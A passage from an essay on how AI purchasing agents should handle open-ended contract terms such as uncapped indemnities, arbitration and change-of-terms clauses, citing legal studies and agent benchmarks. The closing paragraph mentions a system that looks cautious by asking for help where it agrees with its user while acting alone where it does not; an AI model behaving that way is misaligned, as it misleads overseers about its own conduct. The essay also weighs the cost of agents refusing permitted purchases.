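| Term | Most it could cost | What the agent should do |
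|---|---|---|
| Renewal | $240, or $269 with the first month | Cancel it at once if the site allows; otherwise look elsewhere or ask |
| Change by notice | Little if the plan ends after a month; unknown if it continues | Accept for one month with the renewal off, and save a copy of the terms |
| Indemnity | No limit | Look elsewhere, then ask; decline if nobody answers |
| Individual arbitration | No sum of its own | Accept for a small purchase, and opt out later if the terms allow |

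The agent should start with the indemnity, because the other three terms don't matter if the agent leaves the site. The plan costs $29 and the user's limit is $40, so if another site offers the captions for $38 without an indemnity, the agent can buy there without asking and mention the $9 difference afterwards. If all twelve sites require an indemnity, the agent should ask whether the video contains music or footage that belongs to someone else, and explain why that matters.

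This question passes all four tests that Zhang and colleagues used to judge a question's value. The answer is missing from the conversation, the agent cannot look it up, the task depends on it, and the user can supply it. "How much is the renewal?" would fail because the agent can read the price on the page.

An agent can be more lenient about arbitration clauses because they are common and disputes over a $29 purchase usually involve little money. Boyack (2025), in *Abuse of Contract*, examined the online terms of 100 companies and found compulsory arbitration in 66 of them. The share among retailers was 82%, so an agent that refused arbitration would be unable to buy from most of them. Some companies let customers opt out, but typically only by posting a letter within about a month, which few people are likely to do. An agent could write the letter as soon as it has bought the plan and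 ask the user to sign and post it. This would preserve the user's right to sue and cost only a stamp. If the user already has a claim against the company, the agent should stop and ask before accepting, since the new terms might send that claim to arbitration as well.

### Data licences, guarantees and exclusive deals

Some open-ended obligations never cost the user money. Suppose the captioning site takes a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use the video for any purpose. The site needs permission to store and process the video for a month, so the agent can accept that much. Granting the rest is like developing the land in Arrow and Fisher's model, because the user can grant a wider licence later but can't take this one back. The agent should look for a site that deletes uploads, or check whether the service can work from the soundtrack alone. If neither is possible, it should ask the user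 before uploading anything.

A personal guarantee raises a different problem, because it binds someone other than the buyer. A café company might use an agent to open an account with a coffee supplier whose terms make the café's owner personally guarantee everything the company owes, now or later. The company may have authorised the agent to buy coffee, but it cannot promise the owner's house and savings. Each later order by the agent would also raise the amount the owner had guaranteed. Even if the guarantee were limited to $5,000 and six months, the agent should still ask the owner personally, because the company's instruction didn't cover the owner's money.

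An exclusive contract obliges a person to turn down other offers, and nobody knows at signing what those will be. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests agents that operate computers on this case. A user wants to sign an exclusive talent management contract and tells the agent that it is standard and that they trust the other side. In similar tasks, a user wants to sign a lease before someone else takes the apartment, and a new employee has to sign an intellectual property agreement. The agent fails if it signs without reviewing the contract or without warning the user about unread and possibly unfair terms.

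Under the candidate rule, the agent would tell the performer how long the contract lasts, what work it covers and how it ends, and then ask whether to accept it. An exclusive deal for one weekend's event is a bounded commitment that many performers would expect. An exclusive deal for all of a person's work over five years is open-ended in value, even though it has an end date.

### A firm's purchasing agent

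A business can accept risks that would ruin a private user, because it may have insurance, lawyers and many purchases to spread a loss across. Someone at the firm can usually answer a question within a working day, so its agent should rarely have to decline for lack of an answer. The firm can also set more precise limits. For example, it might let the agent accept mutual indemnities capped at the fees paid over the past year and have it send everything else to the legal department.

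A firm's agent can make so many purchases that small liabilities add up to a large one, a danger that consumers don't face. In McCormack's example of a manufacturer whose agent made 12,000 deals in a weekend, even an indemnity capped at $100 per deal would have exposed the company to $1.2 million in liability. A firm therefore needs a limit on its total exposure as well as on each contract. The agent should subtract the maximum liability of each new promise from the total limit and stop when none of it is left.

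A firm's agent should also be more hesitant to accept consumer terms as normal. Boyack cites a 2008 study by Eisenberg, Miller and Sherwin that found mandatory arbitration clauses in about 75% of the consumer contracts surveyed, but in only 10% of the same companies' contracts with other businesses. Companies seem to prefer the courts when the other side can bargain, so a purchasing agent has good reason to ask the supplier for different terms.

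A firm's most serious open-ended obligation may be its dependence on one supplier. A clause that lets a supplier change its prices is much more dangerous when a factory can use only that company's parts than when the contract is for printer paper. The agent can't tell from the clause how long a switch would take, so it needs that information from the firm. It can accept the clause for paper, but for the critical part it should ask a manager, who might negotiate a fixed price or approve a second supplier.

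### Nearly every service can change its terms

An agent that refused every change-of-terms clause would be shut out of most of the internet. In *Sneak in Contracts*, Becher and Benoliel (2021) studied 500 sign-in contracts from the most popular American websites that use them. According to a review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, 479 of the 500 let the company change the terms, and 472 expressly let it do so unilaterally. Boyack found such a clause at all 100 companies studied, and at 98 of them a customer who objected to a change could only leave.

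Companies do use these clauses. Ireland and Beelen's *The Fine Print Is Anything but Sticky* examines 861 versions of the terms of 50 large platforms between 1999 and 2025. Many of the revisions were extensive, and the average length of the terms grew from 2,086 words to 10,562. The platforms updated their terms 1.42 times a year on average. At that rate, someone with 20 accounts would face about 28 updates a year, but a one-month customer of a single service would usually see none.

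These figures also weaken the case for a safeguard that seemed practical, a signed mandate that lets the agent accept such a clause only if the seller promises 30 days' notice. An agent that insisted on notice would have to turn away most sellers. In Boyack's sample, only 15 of the 100 companies promised to notify customers of important changes, and the other 85 expressly disclaimed any duty beyond updating the website. None of the companies in Becher and Benoliel's study promised to tell customers what a change was.

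An agent can partly make up for missing notice of new terms by saving the terms it accepted and comparing them with the current version before each log-in, which almost no person would do. If the only change is a corrected telephone number, the agent can continue. If the new version adds an indemnity or raises the price, the agent should stop before logging in, since a court may treat use of the service as acceptance. The agent has to assess what the changes mean, because a one-word edit can remove a cap.

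Under the candidate rule, the agent therefore accepts a change-of-terms clause when the user can leave without a fee, the agent has switched off automatic renewal or limited what the seller can charge, and the user does not depend on the service for anything hard to move. A three-year contract with an exit fee does not meet these conditions, so the agent should look for another seller or ask the user. This compromise protects future months better than past ones, because leaving may not help a user if the company applies its new terms to an old dispute.

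Legal scholars disagree about whether telling customers more about contract changes would be enough. Becher and Benoliel prefer greater transparency to requiring fresh consent, which they consider too costly. Keren replies in the Jotwell review that companies have used changes to ban class actions, which takes away customers' means of resisting later changes. Agents that compare terms would make transparency more useful than it has been for human readers, but they would not restore a right to sue that a company had already removed.

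### When refusing costs more than accepting

Suppose a client will pay the captioning user $500 if the video is ready by midnight on Sunday. At 11 p.m. the user is asleep, and the only site that can still do the work has the uncapped indemnity in its terms. The user will certainly lose $500 if the agent declines, whereas the site will very probably never invoke the indemnity if the agent accepts. If the video is home footage with no music, most people would want the agent to accept.

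The candidate rule works on average, but it gives the wrong answer in some cases like this, and the user can lose $500 as a result. The agent can prevent most of these errors by asking earlier. On Friday, while the user is still at the keyboard, it can ask what to do if every remaining site demands unlimited cover. The user may say that the video is all their own work and that the deadline matters more. The agent then has a specific answer for an obligation it has not yet encountered.

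An agent making an everyday purchase may be right to ask about an uncapped indemnity even if asking costs $1 and providers' data show that the indemnity costs the average user only 20 cents. That average combines people who upload birthday videos with people who upload pirated films, and the user's answer helps the agent tell them apart. Many people would also pay more than 20 cents to avoid a small chance of a bill they could never pay, which is why they buy insurance. The user can also answer once for all similar purchases, so a $1 question spread over 50 purchases costs two cents each.

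Data of that kind would still justify a looser default for some services. If claims against people who upload home videos were very rare, an agent that had confirmed the user was uploading one could accept the clause and tell the user afterwards. The case for declining is strongest when the agent knows little about the user and has no data on the clause.

### Users who authorise everything

Some users will tell their agent to accept all terms and stop asking, and they have a strong argument. Adults are allowed to sign bad contracts themselves, and if an agent refuses to do it for them, they may just go to the website and click "I agree" without reading, losing an hour and accepting the same indemnity.

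The argument assumes that the user knows what they are choosing. People are usually the best judges of their own interests when they can see what is on offer and change their minds later. A general permission given during set-up covers contracts the user has not seen, some of which cannot be undone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to choose, and real authority, which is the capacity to put one's choice into practice. A user who has approved everything in advance still has the formal authority to object, but has no information on which to do so.

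When a user tells an agent to "accept everything", the agent should treat this as permission for ordinary terms and ask separately about the few severe kinds of obligation, much as a power of attorney needs express words for certain acts. It could ask, "Does that include promises to pay a company's legal costs without any limit?" If the user says yes, the agent should accept those terms too. It can suggest that the permission expire after a few months, and it should list the terms it has accepted, but it should not keep asking the user to reconsider.

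The tests in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* are compatible with this approach. The user who fears losing the apartment has no time to read the lease, but the agent can read it in seconds and describe the two worst clauses. If the user still wants to sign, the agent has protected them as far as it can without deciding for them where to live.

### Sellers who learn the rule

Once sellers know how agents behave, they can write terms to get past them. A captioning company could replace its unlimited indemnity with one capped at $1 million. The rule covers this case because it requires the cap to be within the user's limits. The company could instead spread the obligation over three documents, or word it so vaguely that the agent cannot work out the most the user could owe. The agent should treat a term it cannot interpret as open-ended.

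A seller might also add a dozen odd but harmless clauses so that the agent keeps interrupting the user until they approve everything at once. The agent can resist by sending the user only one message per seller, with the worst terms at the top, and moving to the next seller if one message is not enough.

Sellers can also take advantage of timing. If the site shows its indemnity clause only after the agent has uploaded the video and closed the other eleven sites, the user is in the same position as the power plant. The agent should read the terms before it uploads anything and keep a second site available until the purchase is complete.

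A user can do worse when the other side knows their agent will give in than when it knows the agent will refuse. In a negotiation printed in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), two agents divided $100. One user had told their agent to give up $43 if the other side would not accept $42. The other side held firm at $43, and the agent conceded. An opponent who knew of that instruction would have had good reason to hold firm. A seller who knows that agents will walk away from an unlimited indemnity has a reason to cap it, as long as a competitor offers better terms.

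The agent in that negotiation also treated its acceptance as tentative and asked its user to approve the exact terms before the deal became final. Shopping agents can do the same where the seller lets a cart or reservation wait, but not where the click forms the contract.

### How to report a refusal

An agent that declines should quickly tell the user that the task is unfinished. It should first say what it did and did not do, then identify the term, explain the term's worst effect in ordinary words, and offer a next step. For the captioning purchase, it might write: "I haven't bought the captions. Every site within your $40 limit would make you pay its legal costs, with no cap. One site without that term costs $52. Do you want it?"

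Zhang and colleagues' criteria for readable questions are a useful check on such a message. The user should understand what the agent needs and why, see only one request, and be able to answer without having to work out jargon. The agent can link to the clause for anyone who wants the exact wording. It should not call the clause illegal without good grounds, because a term can be bad for the customer and still be binding.

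The agent should tell the user whether it refused a purchase or failed to complete it. If the terms would not load, the agent can try again, but if they contain an unlimited indemnity, the user needs to decide whether to accept it. If the agent reports both as "checkout unsuccessful", the user may go to the site and accept the clause by hand. The agent should also report substitutions it made without asking, such as choosing a $38 plan over a $29 one to avoid an indemnity, so that a user who doesn't care about indemnities can tell it to stop paying extra.

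The agent could send the seller a shorter message that names the clause and the change that would have saved the sale. It should leave out the user's budget and deadline, which the seller could exploit. If a hundred agents a week left the captioning site and gave the indemnity as the reason, the company could compare those lost sales with what the clause saves it.

Providers should record which terms their agents declined or asked about, as well as those they accepted. A count of questions alone could mislead because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, a system could look cautious by often asking for help where it already agrees with its user, and then act alone where it does not.
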